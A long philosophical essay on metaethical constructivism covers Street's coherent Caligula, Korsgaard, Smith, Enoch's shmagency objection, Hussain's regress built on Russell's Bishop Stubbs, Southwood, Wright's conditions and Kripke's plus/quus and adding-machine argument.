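This lets Street allow for mistaken judgements without an independent standard. If the traveller breaks the rule about means and ends because she has never looked at a map, she has made a real judgement and it is false. If she breaks it in full awareness, she has made no judgement that could be mistaken. Sankaran quotes two similar rules. Nobody can in full awareness judge that a fact both is and is not a reason for the same action. And a juror who thinks only evidence counts as a reason to convict can't treat the defendant's haircut as a reason once she sees that it isn't evidence.

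Rules like these are constitutive norms. They can convict a person only of things he has failed to notice, and Caligula has noticed everything.

Street denies that her derivation assumes any values, but according to the handout, step 4 does. Suppose Caligula judges that his cook has conclusive reason to poison the guests, and that the cook can't do so without hemlock. The first three steps work as they did for the traveller, so Caligula's judgements imply that the cook has a reason to get hemlock. But nobody would conclude that the cook really has one. Street must therefore explain why a person's judgements determine that person's own reasons but not anyone else's.

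Her answer is that the question was about *this* agent's reasons, and that we should identify an agent with what she values most strongly and centrally. According to the handout, this is a normative claim that analysing the concept of judgement cannot establish. That seems right. Analysing the concept shows what Caligula's devotion to cruelty commits him to, but a critic who denies that he has any reason to torture people is denying that such a devotion gives him reasons.

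### When an agent's judgements conflict

Most people are less single-minded than Caligula, so Street also needs a rule for conflicts between a person's judgements. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If conclusive reasons always passed from ends to necessary means, Beth would have conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to. Street therefore lets the deeper judgement prevail. A judgement is deeper the more strongly Beth holds it and the closer it lies to the centre of her whole web of judgements. Her judgement about living a long and healthy life is the deeper one, so she should not eat the chili.

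This gives the obvious verdict about Beth and is the same rule Street applied to Joe the smoker. But it favours whatever a person has built a life around. In the comments on his summary, the blog's author describes a surgeon who has devoted himself to healing and is offered a large bribe to botch an operation. Centrality favours refusing. The author then points out that a bad person with a chance to do good is a harder case. For example, a slightly less coherent Caligula who has tortured people for thirty years might see a terrified child one morning and judge that he ought to let her go. On Street's rule, his pity is mistaken because it is less central to him than his cruelty.

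Depth can't settle every conflict either. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person at a café who judges, clearly and at the same time, both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Neither judgement is deeper than the other. On Street's account of what judging involves, she has made no genuine judgement about either dish, so nothing gives her a reason to choose either. Yet both dishes are cheap, filling and pleasant, and most of us would say that she has some reason to have each.

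Street could appeal to the diner's earlier judgement that she ought to have lunch. But the soup is only a sufficient means to lunch, not a necessary one. If the rule were extended to sufficient means, it would also give her a reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger, even though she may firmly judge that she has no reason at all to do so. So on Street's view the muddled diner has no reason to choose soup or salad, while Caligula, whose judgements are perfectly coherent, has many reasons to torture. It is hard to believe that coherence makes this much difference to what reasons people have.

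### Street's answer

Three philosophers whose accounts start from roughly similar materials give different verdicts on Caligula:

| | Has Caligula reason to torture people? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Yes | Judging that anything is a reason commits him to no particular values |
| Korsgaard | No, once he has reflected far enough | Valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity, in other people as well as himself |
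| Smith | No | All fully rational people would want the same thing done in his circumstances |

Street accepts the result that most people find intolerable. In a 2009 article on what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, she tries to explain why it disturbs us more than it should. When we hear about Caligula, we picture a human tyrant. Such a person almost certainly also wants company, admiration and sleep, and much of his cruelty will be a mistake by his own standards. The coherent Caligula has none of these other attachments. He would be more like a visitor from another planet than a bad emperor, so our convictions about what human beings have reason to do may be a poor guide to his reasons.

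If Caligula has a reason to be cruel, that doesn't give anyone else a reason to help him. His victims have every reason to escape, and the rest of us have every reason to lock him up. We can also call him vicious, but Street won't say that he is mistaken about his reasons.

In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) revise Street's account in a way that makes her verdict sound even milder. They point out that when Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself, and that she arrives at a plan, *to buy a calculator*, rather than the claim that Ann has a reason to buy one. So they propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if that plan follows from her plans and beliefs combined. In the simplest case, it follows if she buys a calculator whenever her beliefs are true and she carries out her other plans. They offer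 this as an account of "ought", not of "has a reason", because someone who wants to get to Amarillo may have a reason to start walking north even though he ought to drive.

On their view, to say what someone ought to do is only to say what follows from that person's plans. A logician can say that a conclusion follows from premises she thinks absurd, and in the same way someone who detests Caligula's plans can say that he ought to build a bigger dungeon. This makes the claim much less shocking, but it also leaves out a good deal of what people want from the word "ought". A friend who asks whether she ought to leave her husband is usually wondering whether to keep her present plans, not asking what they entail.

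The main objection to Street is that explaining why we find a verdict disturbing does not show that the verdict is true. Her theory is about what it is for anything to be a reason, so it has to be right about possible agents as well as actual ones. It therefore hardly matters whether any real Caligulas exist, though the blog suggests that followers of Hume might dismiss the case until someone finds one, and one of its readers proposes psychopaths. Street's better point is that our judgements about such an alien creature may be unreliable. That weakens the case against her, but it does not support the view that Caligula has reason to torture.

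### Korsgaard's argument from valuing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kantian constructivism as the most ambitious form of the view, because it derives moral obligations from rational requirements and so makes them binding on every rational being. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to show that even someone like Caligula is committed to morality by the fact that he values anything. In outline:

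1. Human beings can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. What a person treats as a reason depends on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as teacher, daughter or emperor.
3. She could give up most of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons to do anything.
4. Her need for some practical identity comes from her being a reflective creature who needs reasons, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.
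5. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public, so she must value the humanity of other people as well.

Caligula values being an emperor who makes people suffer. If this argument works, he has overlooked that he can value that only because he is a creature who needs reasons, and that his victims are creatures of the same kind.

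Street objects to step 5. Korsgaard in effect asks what reason there is to value anything at all, and presents humanity as the answer. But someone who sets aside all her values to ask this also sets aside everything that could count as an answer. Street compares the question to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying taller than what. If Caligula needs no reason to have values in general, he never has to value humanity as their source.

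A more obvious difficulty for step 6 is that Caligula might accept that his own humanity gives him reasons and care nothing for anyone else's humanity. Korsgaard replies by adapting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no one could have a language that only he could understand. She thinks reasons can't be private any more than meanings can. She argues that if you are tormenting a stranger who cries out and asks how you would like it, you hear her giving you a reason to stop and can't hear her words as mere noise.

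Perhaps most people do, but Caligula can understand her perfectly. He knows that she regards her pain as a reason for him to stop, and her despair when he carries on is part of what he wants. A person can understand that somebody is offering a consideration as a reason without treating it as one, much as an atheist can follow a sermon. Sankaran makes a more limited appeal to the community, arguing that its shared practice of deliberation determines what a judgement commits a person to. If Caligula alone decided what his judgements ruled out, he could never break his own rules. This argument could show that Caligula is wrong about what follows from his aim, but not that he is wrong to have it.

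In a reply published with Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen described an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and has no interest in doing good to people who have done nothing for him. Cohen argued that this code binds the Mafioso in just the way that Korsgaard says morality binds other people. Korsgaard agreed that the code gives him real obligations, but held that if he kept reflecting he would discover a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. Her reply depends on whether reflection must lead there, which steps 5 and 6 were supposed to establish.

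One reader of the blog post suspects that Kantians who call Caligula incoherent have simply changed the meaning of "withstands scrutiny", from consistency among a person's judgements to something more metaphysical. This is a little unfair, since Korsgaard argues that the two go together. But if either step of her argument fails, the suspicion is justified.

### Smith's appeal to convergence

Michael Smith's answer, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies on agreement between agents rather than on a hidden commitment in each of them. He holds that saying someone has a reason to do something means that all fully rational people would want her to do it in her circumstances. Fully rational people are fully informed and deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires more coherent and unified. For example, someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the train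 may come to want to help people in general, because the general desire explains and supports the others.

Smith discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms others. On Smith's analysis, the criminal is claiming that every fully rational person would want this for someone in his position. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance because he sticks to this opinion even though nearly everyone else who has thought about the question disagrees. Caligula would be making a similar claim with even less support.

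It is much less clear that fully rational people would agree. Smith points to disputes that moral argument has helped settle, such as those over slavery and women's rights, which are some evidence that people who reason together come to agree more. But the people who changed their minds about slavery were already capable of compassion, while Caligula responds to suffering only by wanting more of it. Requiring an agent's desires to be unified doesn't rule him out either, because a single aim explains everything he wants, making his desires more unified than almost anybody's.

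Smith also takes a larger risk than Street, because he accepts that there are no normative reasons at all if fully rational people would not converge. If Caligula is fully rational and still wants to torture people, then he has no reason to torture, but nobody else has a reason to refrain. A single possible Caligula would mean that a nurse has no reason to relieve her patient's pain. Smith could avoid this by saying that rational people converge because they recognise moral truths, which is how Sobel reads him, but then their agreement is only evidence of what the reasons are.

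In later work, Smith tried to derive the agreement from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent, he argued, must want not to interfere with the exercise of rational capacities, because someone who reasons over time relies on her later self not to undermine her present reasoning. He then extended this to other people. Caligula can presumably accept that he should not interfere with his own reasoning, but Smith needs a further argument to show that Caligula must also leave other people's reasoning alone. This is much the same gap as the one in Korsgaard's sixth step.

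### Agents and shmagents

Suppose one of these arguments showed that nobody can count as an agent without some respect for other people. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch asks why Caligula should care. Caligula could reply that he is content to be a *shmagent*, a creature very like an agent but without that commitment. Philosophers may refuse to call what he does "action" or "valuing", but he will carry on doing it.

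Enoch compares agency with chess. Trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of what it is to play chess, so someone who merely likes moving carved pieces around a board isn't playing it. But that gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he has a reason to play chess. Enoch argues that, in the same way, norms constitutive of agency give people reasons only if they have a reason to be agents.

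David Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that a chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing, but nobody can step outside agency to ask whether it is worthwhile. Only agents ask for reasons and weigh the answers, so a real shmagent would not be asking anything. Ferrero adds that agency includes the capacity to examine any activity, including itself, so there is no position outside agency from which to examine it.

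Enoch replies that being unable to stop doing something does not give one a reason to do it well. People cursed to play chess all day until they died might still have no reason to care about checkmate. He also denies that the objection has to come from a shmagent, since ordinary agents can point out that a theory has not explained why its norms matter.

How far the reply succeeds seems to depend on how much the theory builds into agency. It is fairly persuasive for thin norms like Street's. If Caligula rejected the rule about means and ends altogether, he wouldn't be pursuing anyone's suffering or anything else. But he already obeys that rule, so it does not condemn him. A norm of respect for humanity would condemn him, but we can easily imagine him rejecting it, since he seems to plan, compare and choose without it. He can also ask, without stepping outside agency, why anyone should believe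 that respect for humanity is part of it.

### Caligula as a counterexample

Realists argue that constructivism is false because it implies that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people for fun, when he has no such reason. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* treats this as part of a familiar complaint that constructivism allows both too many reasons and too few. The example of too few is someone who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything, but whose judgements give him no reason to do so. Both are failures of extensional adequacy that Korsgaard and Smith want to avoid.

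The counterexample requires that Caligula *himself* has no reason to do what he does, or at least that his victims' pain gives him a reason to stop. Almost everyone, including Street, is certain that his actions are monstrous and that other people should stop him. People are probably less certain about his own reasons once they consider them separately from those judgments. Williams would have agreed that Caligula is cruel, but would have called the further charge of irrationality bluff.

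The premise is still plausible. If someone asks what there is to be said in favour of torturing a child, "Caligula would be achieving his aim" seems to be no consideration at all, rather than a small one that the child's agony outweighs. Realists can accept this impression as accurate, whereas Street has to explain why it is mistaken.

Street replies by questioning where the realist's confidence comes from. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues that natural selection heavily influenced what people value, because creatures who cared about their children and companions left more descendants. If there are truths about reasons that hold independently of anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to them. A realist could say that our ancestors survived because they grasped these truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific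 explanation. Her argument challenges the realist's claim to *know* that Caligula is mistaken. It doesn't show that Caligula has reason to torture, since there might be no reasons at all.

More recent work has not given constructivists a new way to condemn Caligula. Greif's 2025 criticism of Street, about the smoker who starts from his weaker value, suggests that constitutive norms require even less than she supposed, in which case they would not exclude any more than she thought. Caligula would presumably still have reason to torture on the thin idea of rationality that Jurjako defended in 2026. But Jurjako allows that it may be an open question whose conception of the rational person is decisive. If it is, someone whose conception rules out delight in torture could deny that Caligula has any reason to torture, and no further fact about Caligula would show the denial to be wrong.

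## Bishop Stubbs and the regress: what makes the procedure itself correct

If people can disagree about who counts as rational, an account that defines reasons by what a rational person would want also has to explain what makes a judgement about rationality correct. Hussain argues that applying the account again, so that the judgement is correct if a rational person would reach it, leaves nothing to make it correct. The argument adapts an objection that Bertrand Russell raised against a theory of truth.

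### Russell's bishop

William Stubbs, a historian and Bishop of Oxford, died of natural causes in 1901, so any theory of truth should count "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the coherence theory as the view that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. In a paper of 1906–7, which Hussain quotes, Russell objects that the proposition about Stubbs coheres very well with some sets. In a novel, for example, Stubbs might poison a canon, a jury might convict him, and his friends might forge the records of a peaceful death. The novel conflicts with what we know, but that counts against it only if what we know is true, and "true" here can't just mean "coherent", because the novel is coherent too.

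In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell restates the point with the example "A murdered B". This proposition is true or false in an ordinary sense, and we rely on that sense when we decide which propositions belong to the whole truth.

Russell was attacking the idealist Harold Joachim, who explained error as confidently taking a partial truth for the truth. Russell imagines a trial in which A swears that B committed a murder and B falsely denies it. Surely a jury is less mistaken if it believes A than if it believes B, however confident it is either way. Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that Joachim and the other idealists never held the coherence theory, and that its name seems to have come from Russell. If they are right, Russell was unfair to Joachim, but the theory Russell described still has the defect he found.

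Ralph Walker, whom Hussain also quotes, gives the natural reply to Russell. A coherence theorist can require propositions to cohere with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the novel. But Walker shows how the objection returns. A thoroughgoing coherence theorist must hold that "People believe that Stubbs died of natural causes" is true only because it coheres with other beliefs. For every sentence in the book, the novelist can add the claim that people believe it, and the longer book will be just as coherent. To exclude it, the theorist needs a fact about what people believe that does not consist in coherence.

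### Constructivism all the way down

Hussain targets what he calls ambitious constructivism, which is supposed to be a new kind of theory about normative claims in general. It is meant to differ from realism, from non-cognitivism (on which such claims express attitudes rather than describe facts) and from error theory (on which they try to describe facts that do not exist). He does not target Rawls, because Rawls explains justice using other normative ideas and does not say what makes those true.

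On Hussain's schema, there is nothing more to the brown grass being a reason for the gardener to water it than that she would want to water it after following a certain procedure. We can describe the procedure with or without normative words.

If the description of the procedure contains no normative terms, facts about reasons are ordinary psychological facts, and the theory is a naturalistic reduction. For example, an agent might have a reason to water the grass if she would want to water it after eight hours' sleep and an hour with a gardening manual. Hussain suggests that Railton's and Smith's theories may be of this kind. He has no argument against such reductions and thinks they probably deserve to be called constructivist, but they aren't a new kind of theory.

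Suppose instead that she has a reason to water the grass if she would want to after deliberating *properly*. We now need an account of "properly". A realist will say there are independent facts about proper deliberation, and a non-cognitivist will say calling deliberation proper expresses approval of it. Whoever is right about "properly" will also be right about reasons, since the theory defines reasons in terms of it. Defining proper deliberation using only norms for belief, such as believing what the evidence supports, would reduce reasons for action to norms for belief. Few people find that plausible, and the norms for belief would still need an account.

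A constructivist might decline to say anything more about "properly". Hussain calls this quietism and does not assess it, though he points out that it leaves the other theories free to supply the missing account. The ambitious constructivist replies that her theory covers every normative claim about action, including the claim that someone deliberated properly. On her view, the truth of that claim consists only in the fact that the procedure, properly followed, would yield the verdict that the person deliberated properly. This new claim also contains "properly", so the theory applies to it too, and so on without end. Hussain calls this "constructivism all the way down".

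He then brings back the bishop, with a claim about his rationality instead of his death. The same theory produces two sequences:

| | Claim | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stubbs was irrational | Stubbs was not irrational |
| Step 1 | The procedure would yield the verdict that he was irrational | The procedure would yield the verdict that he was not |
| Step 2 | The procedure would yield the verdict that step 1 of this column holds | The procedure would yield the verdict that step 1 of this column holds |
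| Step 3 | The procedure would yield the verdict that step 2 of this column holds | The procedure would yield the verdict that step 2 of this column holds |

Stubbs can't have been both irrational and not irrational. But according to the theory, all there is to step 1 holding, in either column, is that step 2 holds, and all there is to step 2 holding is that step 3 does. The columns are exactly alike in this respect, so nothing could make one hold rather than the other. It therefore doesn't help to reply that the procedure would in fact give only one of these verdicts.

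An endless queue has the same structure. Suppose each person in it says only "The person behind me is telling the truth". They could all be telling the truth or all be saying something false, without contradiction. Asking people further back doesn't help, because each of them only vouches for the person behind them.

### Replies to the argument

Hussain worries that Stubbs will be both rational and irrational, or neither, "for all of us". This is different from a charge of relativism, since a relativist theory might make Stubbs rational for some people and irrational for others. The argument also isn't about how anyone could *know* whether he was irrational.

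Similar sequences exist for any claim, but Hussain denies that this shows the argument proves too much. If the grass is brown, then it is true that it is brown, true that this is true, and so on. We can construct the same sequence for "The grass is not brown", and nobody concludes that the grass has no particular colour. Hussain's explanation is that every later member of such a sequence depends on the first, and the first depends on the grass, whereas each member of the constructivist's sequence depends on the one after it.

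The constructivist could try to stop at step 1 by saying that the procedure's verdict makes itself the case. Hussain replies that she would then have no account of step 1, and that the verdict's denial could make itself the case just as easily. She could also require that someone actually carry out the procedure, as people do when they gamble. Hussain thinks this would leave a vast number of normative questions unanswered, and the theory would still have to explain what it is for the procedure to have produced its result.

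A more promising reply is that the procedure need not be entirely normative. Hussain allows ordinary facts into the description of the procedure and its conditions, so each step might leave a smaller normative question than the last. "Did the gardener deliberate properly?" might become "Was she attentive enough?", and that might become "Did she read the whole page?" The sequence then ends in an ordinary fact that can distinguish the claim from its denial. This seems to be a good way to save constructivism, but not the ambitious kind, because it makes the theory a naturalistic reduction.

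The problem, Hussain writes, is that "at the most fundamental level" nothing makes one normative claim correct rather than another. He finds it hard to tell whether this objection is fatal. His version is abstract enough to leave the ambitious constructivist some hope, and he does not claim to have come close to proving her position impossible. But he thinks she has work to do before we have any reason to believe that her theory can survive.

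For most of the argument, Hussain assumes that the constructivist has already found the right procedure. Without this assumption, another difficulty arises, one closer to Russell's novel. Suppose one procedure requires people to imagine their options vividly and another rules this out because it distorts judgement. If each procedure is used to decide which procedure is proper, each may well yield the verdict that it is the proper one. A constructivist who accepts one of these verdicts because the right procedure produced it has assumed what she was trying to establish.

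In Southwood's cricket example, one person thinks that a batsman is out when the umpire gives him out, and another thinks he is out when the bowler's appeal is louder than 100 decibels. Southwood uses the example to show that people who disagree about procedures may be disagreeing about what it *is* to be out, and not only about which batsmen are. He is right, but these two people can look up the laws of cricket, which get their authority from a vote and not from any umpire's decision. If reasons are constructed all the way down, people who disagree about the procedure for determining reasons have no similar laws to look up.

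### What fair bets presuppose

Even fair betting depends on requirements that no bet could have established, although no independent standard determines who should end up with the money. Southwood points out in a note that Rawls assumes the bets have an expected gain of zero, people make them voluntarily, and nobody cheats. These requirements have to be in place before the first bet.

Suppose Ana and Ben can't agree on which coin to use. Ben's has two heads and Ana's has two tails. They decide to toss for it, with heads for Ben's coin and tails for Ana's. If they toss Ben's coin, they should use Ben's, and if they toss Ana's, they should use Ana's, so each coin passes its own test. They can settle the matter with a fair coin, but they need to know what a fair coin is before they toss it.

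Even the requirement of zero expected gain is open to dispute. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red. Someone who bets 1 on red has an expected gain of 18/37 × 1 + 19/37 × (−1) = −1/37, an expected loss of nearly 3 per cent of the stake. On Rawls's assumption this is not a fair bet. Many people would say it is fair enough if the player knows the odds and enjoys the game. More spins of the wheel will not settle this dispute, because it is about what makes a bet fair.

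None of this is a problem for Rawls. He can defend rules for betting with arguments from outside the game, and his theory of justice works in a similar way. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* explains that his principles emerge from an imagined choice that assumes the freedom and equality of persons and doesn't construct them. But someone who tries to construct *every* normative truth about action has no other such truths to defend the rules of her procedure with.

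### Southwood's standards of correct reasoning

Southwood thinks constructivists should start from these rules. He first considers the usual definition of constructivism, in terms of a procedure. Street objects that this definition does not distinguish constructivism from ideal observer theories such as Brandt's. Southwood replies, in defence of the definition, that a constructivist's procedure ends in a decision, choice or agreement, whereas Brandt's therapy ends in authentic desires.

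He is more impressed by her objection that the procedure often explains nothing. Suppose everyone making Rawls's imagined choice would reject a caste system. They would reject it because it denies that people are equals, and that denial, rather than their rejection, seems to be what makes the system unjust. A defender of the usual definition could reply that Rawls is therefore not a constructivist, but Southwood thinks a definition that excludes Rawls can't be right.

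Southwood also rejects Street's alternative, which asks what follows from a standpoint. Her definition does not easily fit David Gauthier, who derives morality from rules that it would be instrumentally rational for each individual to be disposed to follow. Gauthier starts from many people's desires rather than one set of judgements about reasons. The definition could perhaps be stretched to cover him, but Southwood thinks Street's idea of what "follows" has a deeper problem.

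Suppose a man judges that he must catch the noon train and that he can do so only by leaving at eleven. A narrow-scope rule then requires him to judge that he has a reason to leave at eleven. A wide-scope rule only forbids him to hold both judgements while denying that he has such a reason, so he could also obey it by deciding that he need not catch the train. Because a wide-scope rule doesn't determine which judgement he must make, nothing follows from his standpoint on Street's definition unless the rules are narrow in scope. Her definition also requires the rules to be constitutive norms. Southwood objects that people can be constructivists without accepting either requirement, and that Rawls's and Scanlon's theories don't appear to involve constitutive norms.

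He defines constructivism as a view about the order of explanation. Constructivists hold that reasons exist because correct reasoning would lead to them, not that reasoning is correct because it responds properly to reasons that already exist. The reasoning is made correct by some set of standards, such as requirements of rationality or rules of deliberation.

The standards must not depend on the truths they are supposed to explain. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to one another, so he can appeal to other reasons, such as a person's reasons for objecting to a proposed principle. A theory of all practical reasons can't do this. Its standards may require a person to be consistent or to take the means to her ends, but they can't include "give great weight to other people's pain", because that is already a claim about reasons.

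This improves on the usual definition because it avoids the obvious circle of explaining reasons by reasoning well and reasoning well by reasons. But it doesn't stop Hussain's regress, because a standard of reasoning can be normative without being a truth about reasons. One such standard is "One ought not to intend an end and refuse the only means to it", and we can still ask what makes it correct. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* asks whether constructivists must give a constructivist account of such norms too, which would restart the regress.

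Southwood sees this difficulty. Constructivism becomes a form of naturalism if conventions make the standards correct, a form of realism if the standards are irreducible normative facts, and a form of expressivism, a kind of non-cognitivism, if talk of standards only expresses attitudes. Each answer would stop the regress, but constructivists would have to give up their claim to offer a new kind of theory. Southwood says this may be all right, although Korsgaard and Street clearly hoped for more.

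Southwood is not optimistic about Street's answer, that the standards are constitutive of valuing, because he can easily imagine people who value things and break the standards. He would prefer to connect the standards with "the thing to do", his term for the answer to practical reason's question of what to do. He admits that this depends on "a very big 'if'". Hussain's question also seems to remain, because an answer about what to do can be right or wrong, and Southwood has not yet explained what would make it right.

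He also worries that his standards will produce reasons that nobody has. If someone intends to kill you and can do it only by putting arsenic in your coffee, rationality may require him to intend to do so, but it doesn't seem to follow that he has any reason to. Southwood suggests that constructivists should first explain only reasons relative to a standpoint, then derive objective reasons from them in a way that excludes the poisoner's. But they will need a standard for deciding which reasons to exclude.

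### Wright's conditions

Crispin Wright has proposed tests for when good judgements determine the facts instead of merely tracking them, though he is not trying to defend constructivism about all reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains these tests using colour, which passes them.

One might begin by saying that a thing is red if and only if a good observer would judge it red in good conditions. But suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs the light on to judge its colour, and when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green. It was red in the dark, though no observer in good conditions would have judged it red. This is the conditional fallacy again. Wright avoids it by moving the conditions to the front:

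If the conditions are good, then x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red.

For colour, good conditions include a full view of the object in the light found out of doors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight and understand what "red" means. Wright then asks whether the statement as a whole meets four conditions:

1. *A priori.* Anyone who understands "red" can know that the statement is true by thinking about it, without doing experiments.
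2. *Substantial.* The good conditions do not amount to "whatever it takes" to get the colour right.
3. *Independent.* They do not presuppose any facts about the colour of the object.
4. *Extremal.* Nothing explains why the statement meets the other three conditions better than the hypothesis that such judgements determine colour.

The fourth condition is needed because of cases like pain. On Wright's assumptions, people who judge that they are in pain are always right, but their judging does not put them in pain. Their judgements are right because they can't be in pain without being aware of it. Nothing similar seems to explain why daylight judgements of colour are right, so Wright concludes that these judgements determine what colour things are.

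Shape fails Wright's tests for dependence on judgement. To judge whether a table top is square, one has to look at it from several positions, and its shape must not change in the meantime. Requiring a stable shape presupposes a fact about shape, which violates the independence condition. Several people could avoid this problem by looking from different positions at the same moment. But shape can also be measured with rulers, and only experience can show that good visual judgements agree with careful measurements, so the statement about shape is not a priori. However, the tests may not separate colour from shape as cleanly as Wright intends. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of a similar view about people's intentions would also make shape depend on judgement.

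Suppose a person is in good conditions for judging her reasons if she knows all the relevant facts and *gives each of them the weight it deserves*. It is a priori that such a person will judge correctly. But this specification fails the substantiality condition, because giving each fact the weight it deserves is whatever it takes to get the answer right. It also fails the independence condition, because how much weight a fact deserves is a truth about reasons. A realist could accept the specification, so it doesn't support the claim that the person's judgement determines what her reasons are.

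The obvious repair is to delete the words about weight and require only full information and consistency, which we can describe without mentioning reasons. The specification may then be substantial and independent, but it is no longer clearly a priori. Someone who thinks that Caligula, however well informed and consistent, has no reason to torture anyone does not seem to misunderstand the word "reason". We don't have to choose between these failures with colour, because people who agree about the light and the observer's eyes rarely go on to ask whether the shirt is *really* red.

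Putting the conditions first has another drawback, which Hussain notes briefly. Wright's statement about colour implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark, and a similar statement about reasons would imply nothing about people who are badly informed or confused. So good judgement determines only part of the truth about colours or reasons. We can leave the chameleon's colour in the dark to biologists, but a constructivist about all reasons still has to explain what makes it true that an ignorant hiker should look up the mushrooms before she eats them.

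## The faulty adding machine: when an output counts as an error

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that it is hard to say what makes an answer a mistake, even when someone is only adding two numbers. His argument threatens any account on which a person's responses under ideal conditions determine what is correct for her, although he wasn't writing about reasons for action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", which is why some philosophers credit it to a fictional "Kripkenstein".

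### Plus and quus

Suppose that Vera has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks what makes her so sure that this answer fits what she has always meant by "+". Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus. As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

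x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer Vera has given so far is correct for both addition and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, she should now say 125 if she meant addition and 5 if she meant quus. The sceptic, who does not doubt that 68 plus 57 is 125, asks what makes it true that Vera meant addition by "+".

The number 57 has no special importance. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out that for any person some number, perhaps a huge one, is at least as large as any she has calculated with, and the sceptic can use that number instead. The sceptic can also ask what Vera means by "+" today, since her current words and thoughts fit quus as well as her old ones did.

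Vera might reply that she learned a method. To add 68 and 57, she counts out heaps of 68 and 57 beans, pushes them together and counts the result. Kripke's sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items. In that case, the answer is 5. If she cites another rule for applying her first rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

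### Why dispositions do not settle it

A more promising reply is that Vera meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. Nobody asked her for 68 + 57 last year, but if anyone had, she would have said 125.

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing them, so she is not disposed to give any answer. We can define a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and gives 5 for every other pair, and her dispositions fit that function as well as they fit addition.

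Simon Blackburn replied that this sets too high a standard for dispositions. A brittle glass is disposed to shatter when struck in any of infinitely many places, including planets it could never reach intact, and nobody concludes that it is brittle only near the Earth. This works for glass because we know what would happen if an unaltered glass were struck on a distant planet. But Vera couldn't take in a number with a billion billion digits unless her brain became very different, and what she would then say depends on how it changed. Kripke remarks that adding enough extra brain matter might drive a person mad.

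The objection from mistakes seems harder to answer. Some people are disposed to get sums wrong. A man who regularly forgets to carry will say that 57 + 68 is 115. We would say he means addition but adds badly. But if his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean some other function and be computing it correctly.

Occasional slips are easier to handle. Suppose Vera gets each digit of a sum right 99 times in 100, and her slips are independent. Her chance of getting all 100 digits of a long sum right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so she will usually get sums that long wrong. But her wrong answers will vary, and the right one will still come up more often than any other. A defender of dispositions could therefore say that she means the function that yields her most frequent answers. This reply doesn't help with the man who forgets to carry, because he makes the same mistake every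 time.

Kripke also thinks that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. They determine what Vera *will* say, whereas what she means by "+" is supposed to determine what she *should* say. Even if she never made a mistake, that would not explain why she ought to answer 125.

### The adding machine

Kripke argues that a machine's gears alone do not determine which function it embodies, independently of what people mean. A real machine is as finite as Vera, and it can break down. When gears slip or wires melt, we call the resulting outputs malfunctions, but the machine's physical makeup does not determine that they are. A designer with unusual purposes might have relied on a wire's melting at just that point, so a machine that has failed one person could be working perfectly for another. Kripke concludes that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended it to follow.

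A small device accepts two numbers from 0 to 99 and has a two-digit display. Someone enters 57 + 68, and it shows 25. If the designer wanted ordinary addition, the device has failed, because the answer is 125. But 25 is correct if she wanted addition modulo 100, which keeps only the remainder after division by 100. Or she may have built it for a cipher clerk. Clerks using some ciphers add each column separately and never carry, so 7 + 8 gives 5, 5 + 6 gives 1, and the device should have shown 15.

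| What the designer wanted | Correct display for 57 + 68 | Is 25 an error? | Is 15 an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 125 | Yes | Yes |
| Addition modulo 100 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Addition without carrying | 15 | Yes | No |

An engineer who takes the device apart can predict what it will show for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers it accepts. If the wiring is intact, the display matches ordinary addition for the 5,050 pairs whose sum is 99 or less, and addition modulo 100 for all 10,000. She then knows everything about how the device behaves, but not whether it is a good modular adder or an ordinary adder that gets nearly half its sums wrong, because the same wiring would serve for either.

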